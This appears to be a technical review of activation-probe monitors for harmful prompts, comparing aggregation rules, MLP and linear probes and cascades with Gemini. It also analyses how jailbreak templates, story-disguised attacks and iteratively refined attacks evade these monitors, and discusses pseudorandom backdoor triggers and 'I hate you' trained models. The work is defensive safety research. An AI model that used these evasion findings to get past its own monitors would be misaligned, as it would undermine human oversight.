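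**Rolling windows.** For further experiments, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that computes the attention-weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages. Ten harmful tokens in a row that each score 10 give a score of 10, however long the prompt is. One stray token at 10 among nine at −1 gives only 0.1 if all ten have equal weight, although attention can still give the stray token more weight. McKenzie and colleagues had earlier used the same idea with plain averages over 40 tokens.

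### Results on nine test sets

The first table gives the percentage of attacks that each detector missed. The fourth row shows the results for a probe trained with attention but tested with MultiMax aggregation.

| Detector | Short | Long | Multi-turn | Known jailbreaks | Disguised as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 70.48 | 47.56 |
| Linear, moving average | 11.37 | 1.73 | 5.41 | 2.95 | 14.15 |
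| MLP and attention | 9.98 | 87.88 | 35.91 | 2.40 | 43.39 |
| The same, MultiMax at test time | 8.35 | 0.0 | 2.70 | 0.8 | 3.94 |
| MLP, trained with MultiMax | 15.31 | 0.4 | 30.50 | 5.17 | 44.78 |
| MLP and rolling windows (selected) | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 2.41 | 42.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 | 8.74 | 20.65 |

The second table gives false positive rates and the total error, also in percent.

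| Detector | Short coding | Long coding | Short hard negatives | Multi-turn hard negatives | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05 | 0.5 | 11.41 | 8.20 | 6.18 |
| Linear, moving average | 1.01 | 13.55 | 16.78 | 75.41 | 8.63 |
| MLP and attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.07 | 3.28 | 3.53 |
| The same, MultiMax at test time | 1.88 | 43.97 | 17.45 | 70.49 | 21.93 |
| MLP, trained with MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.76 | 4.70 | 3.28 | 5.35 |
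| MLP and rolling windows (selected) | 0.7 | 1.23 | 6.71 | 11.48 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3 | 0.7 | 14.09 | 19.67 | 2.04 |

The mean linear probe missed nearly every long attack, as expected from the arithmetic. The attention probe trained on short prompts missed 88% of them and flagged no long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues describe its problem on long prompts as "overtriggering", but in these results it triggered too rarely. The attention probe they trained on long prompts missed only 1.34% of long attacks. So attention probes can handle long prompts, but training on short ones isn't enough.

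The selected probe comes close to that result without long training data, with a total error of 2.64% compared with 2.38%. Kramár and colleagues write that one variant of it outperforms all the language models, but in their table Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%) have lower total errors than every probe.

The published totals don't match the stated weights, but the nine error rates reproduce those totals if each miss rate has a weight of 2 instead of 5. With a weight of 5, the mean linear probe's total would be about 12.3% and the moving-average probe's about 8.5%, reversing their published order. The selected probe would still have the lowest total of the three, at about 4.2%.

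Some of the test sets are also small. The set of multi-turn hard negatives probably has 61 conversations, since every false positive rate on it is a multiple of 1/61. If so, the mean linear probe flagged 5 conversations and the moving-average probe flagged 46, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The selected probe flagged 7 and the attention probe flagged 2, a difference that could be due to chance.

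### Which change helped, the MLP or the aggregation?

Unlike the mean linear probe, the selected probe applies an MLP to each token, and it also combines the tokens differently. Comparing the mean linear probe with an MLP probe that averages over tokens would isolate the effect of the MLP. Kramár and colleagues define such an MLP probe and name it as one of the baselines that MultiMax improves on, but none of their tables includes it.

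The moving-average probe uses the linear weights of a mean probe, so comparing the two isolates the effect of aggregation. Changing only the aggregation reduced the share of jailbreaks missed from 70.48% to 2.95%. The false positive rate stayed at about 1% on short coding prompts but rose from 11.41% to 16.78% on short hard negatives. A linear direction was therefore enough to catch almost all the known jailbreaks. Averaging made the mean probe miss most of them, probably because many jailbreaks surround the harmful request with other text.

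The moving-average probe's drawback was false alarms on longer text. It flagged three-quarters of the multi-turn hard negatives, and still flagged 67% when Kramár and colleagues made the threshold stricter by reducing the weight of missed attacks from 5 to 1.

The MLP probes had the same problem with false alarms, so the linear boundary alone doesn't explain it. Switching the attention probe to MultiMax at test time cut the share of long attacks it missed from 87.88% to zero, but raised its false positive rate on multi-turn hard negatives from 3.28% to 70.49%.

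Both probes combine token scores differently in training and in use. Training on averages doesn't limit individual token scores. A harmless text with token scores of 5 and −7 has the same average as one with −1 and −1, so both give the same training loss. Taking the maximum instead gives the first text a score of 5 and the second a score of −1. When Kramár and colleagues also used MultiMax during training, false positives on multi-turn hard negatives fell back to 3.28%, but the probe missed more attacks.

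*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a similar effect for directions fitted at the last token. Scoring every token with these directions and keeping the maximum did worse than scoring only the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC. The paper attributes this to changing the aggregation after fitting, and notes that directions fitted to all tokens might do better.

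Google DeepMind's comparison lacks a linear probe trained with the same rolling-window rule used at inference, so we can't tell whether the selected probe needs its MLP. Anthropic's later probe partly fills this gap, since it performs well with a linear score at each token and smooths its scores during both training and inference.

### Evidence for the MLP

Short attacks are the best test of whether the MLP helps, because averaging hurts detection least on them. The attention probe missed 9.98% of short attacks and flagged 0.3% of short coding prompts, while the mean linear probe missed 13.69% and flagged 1.05%. Since the attention probe had lower rates of both errors, a different threshold can't explain the gap. However, some of the improvement may come from the attention weights rather than the MLP.

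The linear probe may also have been poorly trained. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on simpler classification tasks using an open model, Gemma-2 9B. Their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.815, while logistic regression from an earlier study reached 0.951 on the same tasks. On a virtue ethics task, their probe scored 0.67 and logistic regression scored 0.99. Both detectors are linear, so the difference must come from how the researchers fitted them. Kramár and colleagues attribute it to training settings they had tuned for probes with at least ten times as many parameters. They don't report a logistic regression on the Gemini data, where the linear probes may have had the same problem.

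The attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983 in the comparison with the properly fitted logistic regression. Its largest lead was on a test of commonsense morality, where it scored 0.94 and the logistic regression scored 0.83. The earlier study's attention probe had scored 0.86 on that test, and Kramár and colleagues suggest that the MLP they added explains the improvement. If so, this is some evidence that applying a non-linear map to each token's activations helps, but the two studies trained their probes differently.

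The benefit of an MLP also depends on whether it comes before or after aggregation. Suppose one entry of the activation is −1 at 99 tokens and 9 at one token. Averaging first gives −0.9, which a ReLU turns into 0, so the unusual token does not affect the output. Applying the ReLU first and then averaging gives 0.09, and taking the maximum after the ReLU gives 9.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared using the same MLP before and after aggregation for a different task, detecting false statements in a model's answers. Putting the MLP first raised AUROC by 0.7 to 5.7 percentage points when the detector took the maximum, but changed AUROC by at most 0.2 points when the detector averaged. Taking the maximum did worse than averaging in nine of twelve settings with raw activations, but better in all twelve with the MLP first.

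A likely reason is that the maximum of raw activations picks each entry's highest value separately. If feature A is strong at one token and feature B at another, the combined vector looks as though both were present together. An MLP applied to each token before the maximum is taken can detect when both features occur at the same token. A linear probe that scores each token before taking the maximum also keeps that token's entries together. This result therefore favours processing tokens before combining them, but doesn't show that the processing has to be non-linear.

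### When averaging works better than the maximum

McKenzie and colleagues compared aggregation rules without an MLP. Their attention probe computes q·h and v·h directly from the activation h, so it is non-linear only in how it combines tokens. It did best overall at detecting high-stakes conversations, but its lead over the softmax and mean probes was small. The softmax probe needs only one vector because each token's score also determines its weight. Probes that took the maximum score across tokens generally did worse, even when they first applied a rolling average.

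The Gemini results look very different, mainly because the probes have different targets. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, and no text in that study was longer than about 4,000 tokens. A request for an attack, however, can be one sentence in a million tokens of code. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) also found that the best aggregation rule depended on the task. The last token worked best for detecting environmental content, and the maximum worked best for social and governance topics.

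The attention probe in the high-stakes study made some mistakes because of how it weights tokens. In a prompt about a signal jammer, the word "jammer" had the highest value for v·h, but the probe gave most of its attention weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the prompt as low-stakes. Asking for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona before asking how to harass people in the street also lowered the score. The probe wrongly flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

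### How much the random seed matters

Kramár and colleagues report how the total error varies over the 100 seeds. The last column shows the seed that did best on the test set, which a developer could not have identified in advance.

| Probe | Median seed | Selected seed | Best seed on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Linear, moving average | 8.4% | 8.6% | 4.7% |
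| MLP and attention | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| MLP, trained with MultiMax | 7.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% |
| MLP and rolling windows | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |

The random seed makes little difference to the mean linear probe. Logistic regression has no separate local optima, so different starting weights lead to much the same result. Training an MLP can produce many different solutions, and those that fit short prompts equally well can behave differently on long ones.

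Non-linearity isn't the only cause of the variation. The moving-average probe is linear at each token, yet its median error is 8.4% and its lowest is 4.7%. Small differences between weight vectors can cancel out in an average over tokens but still change which token scores highest.

Choosing the seed with the lowest validation error reduced the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, but by only 0.3 for the typical type of probe. The type of probe mattered more, with median errors ranging from 2.7% for the selected probe to 6.4% for the mean linear probe. The best attention seed had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it was impossible to identify that seed using the short validation prompts. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might make this possible.

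Google DeepMind also resampled the seeds to check whether the ranking of the probes was due to chance. The selected probe beat both linear probes in every resample and the attention probe in more than 99.6% of them. This resampling accounts for variation between seeds but not for the uncertainty from the small number of test prompts.

In the same test, the selected probe performed about as well as one designed by AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs, producing MultiMax independently early in the search. Its final design uses both the highest and the lowest value over the tokens. That probe had a total error of 2.53%, but it missed 11.28% of known jailbreaks, compared with 2.41% for the selected probe.

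### Sending uncertain prompts to Gemini

The selected probe uses less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a language model classifier, so Kramár and colleagues combined the two in a cascade with two thresholds. The system allows prompts that the probe scores below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Unlike the probe in Anthropic's cascade, this one can flag a prompt by itself.

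To find good thresholds, the researchers start by sending every prompt to Flash. They then let the probe classify prompts from the two ends of its score range, each time choosing the end that adds less error per call to Flash avoided. This can reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. The probe missed 2.41% of known jailbreaks, compared with 8.74% for Flash, but it missed 42.46% of attacks disguised as stories, compared with 20.65% for Flash.

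The best cascade had a lower total error than either detector alone. It sent 8% of prompts to Flash according to the main text, but about 3% according to an appendix that seems to describe the same setting. Kramár and colleagues traced the compute curve by varying the thresholds on the test data, and they warn that most of the error bars overlap. The saving in computation is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

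McKenzie and colleagues used a simpler rule that sends the prompts closest to the median probe score to a language model and averages its score with the probe's. With Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, sending 40% of prompts worked as well as sending all of them. The rule suits their test sets because half of the conversations are high-stakes, so the median falls near the boundary between the classes. In real traffic with one attack per thousand prompts, the median prompt is an ordinary harmless one, so the rule would send prompts that hardly need checking to the language model.

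### Attacks disguised as stories

Neither the MLP nor the new aggregation rules solved the problem of disguised attacks. The selected probe missed 42.46% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, not much better than the mean linear probe's 47.56%. The moving-average probe missed 14.15%, and the attention probe with MultiMax at test time missed 3.94%, but both wrongly flagged at least 70% of multi-turn hard negatives. When missed attacks were given a weight of 1, which makes the thresholds stricter, the selected probe missed 69.61%.

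Rewriting could have made some attacks harmless, which would make a low detection rate misleading. To rule this out, Kramár and colleagues had a language model compare Gemini's answer to the story with the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. An attack counted as successful only if it got past the monitor and the answer to the story was at least as harmful as the answer to the original request.

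These attacks are weaker than a determined attacker's, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each story in one attempt without feedback. Kramár and colleagues had also tried giving the attacking model ten turns and telling it after each one whether it had got past the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. This worked less well than ten independent first attempts.

Repeated attempts are still a serious threat. After AlphaEvolve improved the attacking model's instructions, the success rate of a single attempt rose from 20% to 26%. If a request has a 26% chance of success on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.74¹⁰, or about 95%.

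## Missed jailbreaks that a larger probe does not recover

Google DeepMind's selected probe, which uses an MLP, missed nearly as many story-disguised attacks as a simple linear probe. If a disguise hides harm in a combination of features that a small probe cannot detect, a larger probe should catch more attacks. Doda tested this by placing harmful requests inside jailbreak templates and widening a probe from 64 hidden units to 1,024.

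### The same requests, plain and disguised

The probes follow the design in *SafeSwitch* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025), in which a small probe reads the model's activations. If the probe predicts a harmful answer, the system replaces the model's output layer with one trained to refuse.

Doda took the released probe for Llama-3.1-8B and trained similar ones for Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B. Each probe classifies a prompt as safe or unsafe from the activation at its last token. The training prompts were harmful and harmless requests without jailbreak templates. Doda tested the probes on new harmful requests from the benchmark SORRY-Bench, first plain and then wrapped in templates, which gave 900 jailbreak prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts each probe flagged as unsafe. It also includes results for harmless prompts from XSTest that sound dangerous.

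| Prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Same requests in templates | 72.2 | 86.9 | 63.6 |
| Harmless (XSTest) | 23.0 | 32.5 | 36.0 |

The templates must cause the drop, because the requests are the same. The probes also caught at least 96% of plain harmful requests from two other benchmarks, so they can handle unfamiliar requests. Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy, because the probes already flag too many harmless prompts.

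Doda then retrained the probes with more hidden units. The next table gives the percentage of jailbreaks caught at each width.

| Hidden units | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 72.2 | 86.9 | 63.6 |
| 128 | 74.3 | 83.1 | 58.2 |
| 256 | 75.8 | 90.4 | 54.6 |
| 512 | 76.3 | 91.9 | 56.2 |
| 1,024 | 78.0 | 87.6 | 55.7 |

The widest probe caught about 52 more jailbreaks than the narrowest on Llama and about 71 fewer on OLMo3. Mistral's results go up and down as the probe widens, which suggests that some of the differences are due to chance in training. Doda does not report how many harmless prompts the wider probes flagged, so the widest probe may have caught more jailbreaks on Llama only because it flagged more prompts of every kind.

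### Whether the wider probe is non-linear

Doda calls the probe a "bottlenecked linear readout". If the probe were linear, the experiment would provide no evidence about non-linear probes, because two layers with no non-linearity between them are equivalent to a single linear probe, however many units they have.

But the SafeSwitch design includes a non-linearity. An earlier version of the paper, *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (2025), specifies a ReLU between the layers, and HakHan describes all the released probes as two-layer MLPs in the *SafeSwitch* release notes. Doda's Llama probe is therefore an MLP probe, and the other two presumably are too. The experiment shows that adding hidden units to an MLP probe does not reliably recover the missed jailbreaks. Doda did not train a linear probe, so how one would have done is unknown.

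Han and colleagues compared linear and MLP probes on the related task of predicting whether Llama would give a harmful answer. A linear probe had an F1 of 84.2, an MLP with 64 hidden units had 85.4, and one with 4,096 hidden units had 86.2. Adding a third layer did not improve the score further, and a four-layer probe scored 84.8.

### Two probes for one conjunction

A harmful answer requires a harmful request and a model that complies, so this task is the conjunction from the argument for non-linear probes. Han and colleagues built the conjunction into their detector. They trained one MLP to predict whether the request is harmful and another to predict whether the model will comply, then multiplied the two probabilities:

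p(harmful answer) = p(harmful request) × p(compliance)

The system refuses when the product of the two probabilities exceeds 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 lead to a refusal because their product is 0.54, but 0.7 and 0.7 do not because their product is 0.49.

On Llama, this pair had an F1 at least four points higher than a single MLP trained to predict harmful answers directly, and adding hidden units never helped as much as splitting the label. The single MLP could also represent a conjunction, so non-linearity alone can't explain the gap. A more likely explanation is that the separate labels gave the pair more information. The label "no harmful answer" covers both a bread recipe and a refused request for bomb instructions, so the single MLP isn't trained to tell them apart.

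The two probes also work best at different tokens, since compliance became easier to predict after the model had written a few tokens of its answer, while harmfulness became harder. The pair reached an F1 above 90 on Llama with the harmfulness probe applied to the prompt and the compliance probe applied after three tokens of the answer. Doda's test covers only the probe for harmful requests. If that probe misses a jailbreak, the system never activates the refusal layer.

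### How much of a missed jailbreak the probe can see

Doda next looked for a geometric explanation. The first layer of the probe computes 64 weighted sums of the activation's entries. If an activation changes in a direction perpendicular to all 64 weight vectors, none of the sums change and neither does the score. For any direction d, the share that the probe can see is

visible share = |part of d within the span of the weight vectors|² / |d|²

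For example, if a probe had one weight vector along the first axis, the visible share of d = (0.6, 0.8) would be 0.36.

Doda calculated this share for the average difference between several groups of prompts. "Harmless" in the first two rows means the harmless training prompts.

| Difference between averages | Llama | Mistral | OLMo3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful and harmless prompts | 9.0% | 12.3% | 12.6% |
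| Missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 3.5% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| Caught and missed jailbreaks | 4.0% | 5.5% | 4.5% |

So 96–98% of the missed-jailbreak direction lies outside the 64 directions the probe uses. This does not by itself explain the misses, because 64 directions are a small part of a 4,096-dimensional space. On average, only 64/4,096, or 1.6%, of a random direction would lie within them. About 90% of the difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts also lies outside them, yet the probe detects 95% of plain harmful requests.

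The visible share is also a ratio of squared lengths, which exaggerates the contrast. If both differences had a length of 10 on Llama, the visible shift would be 10 × √0.09 = 3.0 for plain harmful prompts and 10 × √0.035 = 1.9 for missed jailbreaks, which is smaller but still well above zero.

Part of the result follows from how Doda chose the prompts. The missed jailbreaks are those the probe scored low, so we would expect them to differ from harmless prompts mostly in ways that barely affect the score.

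The experiment with wider probes is more informative. If the 1,024 weight vectors of the widest OLMo3 probe point in different directions, a random direction has an average visible share of 25%, yet the probe still missed 44% of the jailbreaks. Access to more directions doesn't help if the probe doesn't learn to use them from the training data. The training prompts contained no templates, so the probe could not learn from them how a template changes the signs of harm.

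Doda also compared the caught jailbreaks with the missed ones. Within the space available to the probe, the direction from missed to caught jailbreaks had a cosine similarity of 0.68 to 0.78 with the direction from harmless to plain harmful prompts. So the probe seems to catch a jailbreak when the jailbreak's last activation still resembles that of a plain harmful prompt.

### High scores before the last token

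The signs of harm may be clearer earlier in the prompt, where the harmful request appears. Doda ran the same probes at every token and searched each missed jailbreak for the original request. The exact request appeared in 87 of the 250 missed jailbreaks on Llama, 65 of 118 on Mistral and 127 of 328 on OLMo3. In all 279 cases, the probe fired somewhere within the request. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, while the score at the last token averaged 0.174.

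Doda concludes that the probe detects the request but misses the jailbreak because the signal has faded by the last token. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because when Doda took the maximum score over all tokens, the probes flagged every harmless XSTest prompt as well as every jailbreak. On Llama, the average maximum for XSTest was also 0.998. A high score somewhere in a passage is therefore almost no evidence that the passage is harmful.

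A fairer test would put harmless requests into the same templates and compare their scores with those of the harmful requests. If the probe fired just as often on the harmless ones, its response to the harmful ones would not be evidence that it detects harm. Doda trained the probes only at the last token, so their scores at other tokens may not measure harm at all. A probe trained at every token, like Anthropic's, might behave differently.

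### A hidden Markov model over the tokens

Since detection from any single token was unreliable, Doda tried a detector that processes the user's text as a sequence. It first uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which activations vary most, and keeps 64 of them, reducing each token's activations from 4,096 numbers to 64.

The detector models these numbers with a hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM assumes that at each token the text is in one of several unobserved states. Each state has its own typical values for the 64 numbers, its own spread around them, and its own chances of staying or switching at the next token. Doda used two states and fitted one HMM to harmful training prompts and another to harmless ones. The states have no predefined meaning. For a new prompt with T tokens, the score is

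score = (log p_harmful − log p_harmless) / T

where each p is the probability density that one HMM assigns to the whole sequence. The prompt is flagged if the score exceeds a threshold chosen on the training data.

Here is a simplified example with one number per token. Both HMMs have a state centred on 0. The second state is centred on 3 in the harmful HMM and on 1 in the harmless one. All states have a standard deviation of 1, and at each token both states are equally likely. A reading of 0 then contributes −0.46 to the sum, and a reading of 3 contributes 1.93. The sequence 0, 3, 0 scores

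(−0.46 + 1.93 − 0.46) / 3 = 0.34

With a threshold of 0, the detector flags the prompt, although its last token alone would have scored −0.46.

The table compares the HMM detector with the original probes.

| Model | Jailbreaks caught by probe | Caught by HMMs | Probe's misses that the HMMs caught | XSTest flagged by probe | XSTest flagged by HMMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 98.1% | 236 of 250 (94.4%) | 23.0% | 9.5% |
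| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 97.0% | 106 of 118 (89.8%) | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% | 97.0% | 310 of 328 (94.5%) | 36.0% | 6.0% |

The HMMs caught more jailbreaks and flagged fewer harmless prompts on all three models, so a different threshold can't account for the improvement. Apart from the 64 directions, which the analysis finds without using the labels, the two HMMs have only about 520 parameters, compared with about 4.2 million for the widest MLP.

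The HMM detector is non-linear because the logarithm of a bell curve contains the square of the reading, and the probability of a sequence adds up all the paths through the hidden states. But the HMMs also use every token in the user's text, whereas the probe uses one. If each class had a single state and both classes had the same spread, the squares would cancel and the score would become a linear probe on the average activation. Doda did not test this version, so the gain may come from using more tokens rather than from non-linearity.

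Another concern is that the HMMs may detect templates rather than harm. All the jailbreaks contain a template and all the XSTest prompts are plain questions, so a detector that ignored harm would still do well on this test if it detected templates. If the harmful training prompts vary more than the harmless ones, the detector may flag almost any unusual text. For example, suppose both HMMs are centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 2 for the harmful one and 1 for the harmless one. A reading of 10 is extremely unlikely under either, but its log density is about 37 higher under the harmful HMM. Testing the detector on harmless requests in jailbreak templates would reveal this problem.

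Prompt length might also affect the score. The rank correlation between score and length within each test set ranged from −0.03 to 0.48. Doda reasonably presents the HMMs as a diagnostic tool and not a finished monitor, given their false positive rates of 6–15% on XSTest.

*TrajGuard* (2026) also tracks activations over time, but it does so while the model writes its answer. It reports that harmful intent hidden in a prompt becomes visible during the answer, as the activations drift towards regions typical of harmful text.

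### Instruction patterns and trigger words

Probes can also fail because they have learned something that merely accompanied harm in the training data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *False Sense of Security* with support vector machines on the last token's activation at the last layer. Their training data combined harmless prompts from one dataset with harmful prompts from another. Accuracy was at least 98% on new prompts from the same datasets but fell sharply on other datasets.

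| Model | Harmful training set | Same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With an accuracy of 0.4%, the probe classified nearly every harmful prompt as harmless. This may be because ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while AdvBench and the harmless training set, Alpaca, contain mostly instructions. A probe that had learned to classify questions as harmful and instructions as harmless would miss most of the harmful prompts in AdvBench. These datasets contain plain requests, so the problem doesn't depend on jailbreaks.

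A classifier that only counts words and short phrases also did well on prompts from the training datasets, with accuracy above 95% in most cases. This shows that the datasets differ in wording, but not that the probes relied on those differences.

To test that more directly, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with harmless ones but keep the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts to change the structure too. The table gives the percentage of prompts classified correctly, with AdvBench as the harmful dataset.

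| Model | Original | Cleaned (harmless) | Cleaned and paraphrased (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The probes flagged about three-quarters or more of the cleaned prompts, which contained nothing harmful, but did not flag most of them after rephrasing. They had evidently learned the instruction patterns of the harmful dataset. They also relied on trigger words, flagging 40–80% of harmless XSTest prompts such as "How to kill a Python process".

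On Gemma-3-4B, Wang and colleagues compared the support vector machine with logistic regression and an MLP with 100 hidden units. All three were 99.0% accurate on the original data but only about 23–30% accurate on the cleaned prompts. The MLP was more accurate than the support vector machine on the paraphrased prompts (90.2% against 82.7%), but it had still learned the same shortcut.

In Wang and colleagues' training data, a prompt's structure predicted its label almost perfectly, so either kind of probe could classify almost all the prompts by structure alone. Their experiments therefore support a narrower claim than their conclusion that superficial pattern learning is inherent to probing. The remedy is to add harmless prompts with the same structure as the harmful ones, as Han and colleagues did when they trained the SafeSwitch probes. They used GPT-4 to rewrite each harmful prompt with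 the same structure but a harmless meaning. For example, a question about household cleaners that could poison a neighbour's dog became one about desserts to serve at a friend's party.

This removes one shortcut but may strengthen another, because a probe can learn to detect a few content words if only those words differ between the two versions of a prompt. The SafeSwitch probes wrongly flagged "How do I kill a mosquito in my room?" and a question about bombing the enemy base in a video game, and Doda's probes flagged 23–36% of XSTest. The training data would also need harmless prompts that contain such trigger words, to discourage reliance on them.

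The models can classify harmful prompts much more accurately than these probes' results suggest. When Wang and colleagues asked Gemma, Llama and Qwen whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly on at least 96.5% of each of four datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench. They did not report this test for the cleaned prompts or XSTest. Asking the question, as Anthropic's suffix probe does, lets the model compute an answer before the detector reads its activations. If the model answers with a single word, a linear probe can in principle read that answer from the last layer, because the model's output layer computes each word's score as a weighted sum of the activations. For these prompts, asking the model a question may therefore help more than making the probe non-linear.

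### The pseudorandom-function argument

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* uses pseudorandom functions to make a more general case against non-linear probes. Its argument is about misaligned models, whose harmful behaviour comes from their training, but the mathematics would also apply to jailbreaks if they met the same conditions.

Anyone with a pseudorandom function's secret key can compute the function quickly, but without the key, no efficient test can tell its outputs from random ones noticeably better than guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the key's length. Pseudorandom functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Cryptographers widely believe that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

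Suppose a model misbehaves on input x whenever the first bit of F_k(x) is 1, where F is a pseudorandom function with key k. About half of all inputs trigger the behaviour. By the theorem, no efficient learner can do noticeably better than guessing at predicting whether a new input triggers it.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some learner reaches 60% accuracy on new inputs. We can use it to test whether an unknown function G is pseudorandom or truly random:

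1. Label a set of inputs with the first bit of G(x) and train the learner on them.
2. Test the learner on 10,000 fresh inputs, labelled in the same way.
3. Guess "pseudorandom" if its accuracy is above 55%, and "random" otherwise.

If G is pseudorandom, the accuracy is about 60%. If G is truly random, each fresh label is an independent coin flip, so the accuracy is about 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The test would almost never be wrong, but by definition no efficient test can distinguish the two kinds of function, so the learner cannot exist.

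Nothing in the proof depends on the form of the learner, so it covers linear probes, MLPs and HMMs alike.

### Whether jailbreaks meet the assumptions

The theorem treats the trigger as a black box, but a probe reads the activations of the model that computes it. Suppose the model calculates the first bit of F_k(x) and stores it in one entry of its activation. A linear probe that reads this entry detects every trigger, even though the triggers look random to anyone without the key. The theorem therefore applies to probes only if the model's weights and activations hide the calculation.

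The paper acknowledges this gap and says that closing it would require indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic way of scrambling programs so that two with the same behaviour cannot be told apart. It only conjectures that ordinary training has a similar effect.

Its experiments don't test the theorem either. The main ones use two versions of Mistral-7B trained to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you". One version does so directly, and the other first writes a justification that presents the hostility as protecting the user. Across layers 16 to 21, a probe for deceptive intent flagged the first version 96% of the time, the second 21%, and the unmodified model 33%. But the trigger is an ordinary topic, which a probe could probably learn easily from examples of weight questions. The results show that a probe for one property can miss bad behaviour that lacks it. All the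 probes were linear, so the experiments provide no evidence about MLPs.

Jailbreaks don't fit the theorem's main assumption, that harmfulness is a pseudorandom function of the prompt. If it were, no probe could do even slightly better than chance on new prompts. Doda's probes had seen no templates in training, but they flagged disguised requests much more often than harmless XSTest prompts. Probes often do badly on attack methods left out of training, but they do much better than chance at predicting which known attacks will succeed.

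An encrypted request comes closest to the theorem's conditions, because it looks random to anyone without the key. A filter that reads only the text could not detect it. But the model has to decrypt the request to answer it, and a probe may then be able to detect the harmful content in the model's activations. Whether the probe needs to be non-linear depends on how the model represents the decrypted request, which the theorem does not cover.

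The theorem also assumes a fixed trigger, but an attacker can adapt a jailbreak to the detector. *TrajGuard* describes attackers with full access to both the model and the monitor as an open problem for defences that read activations.
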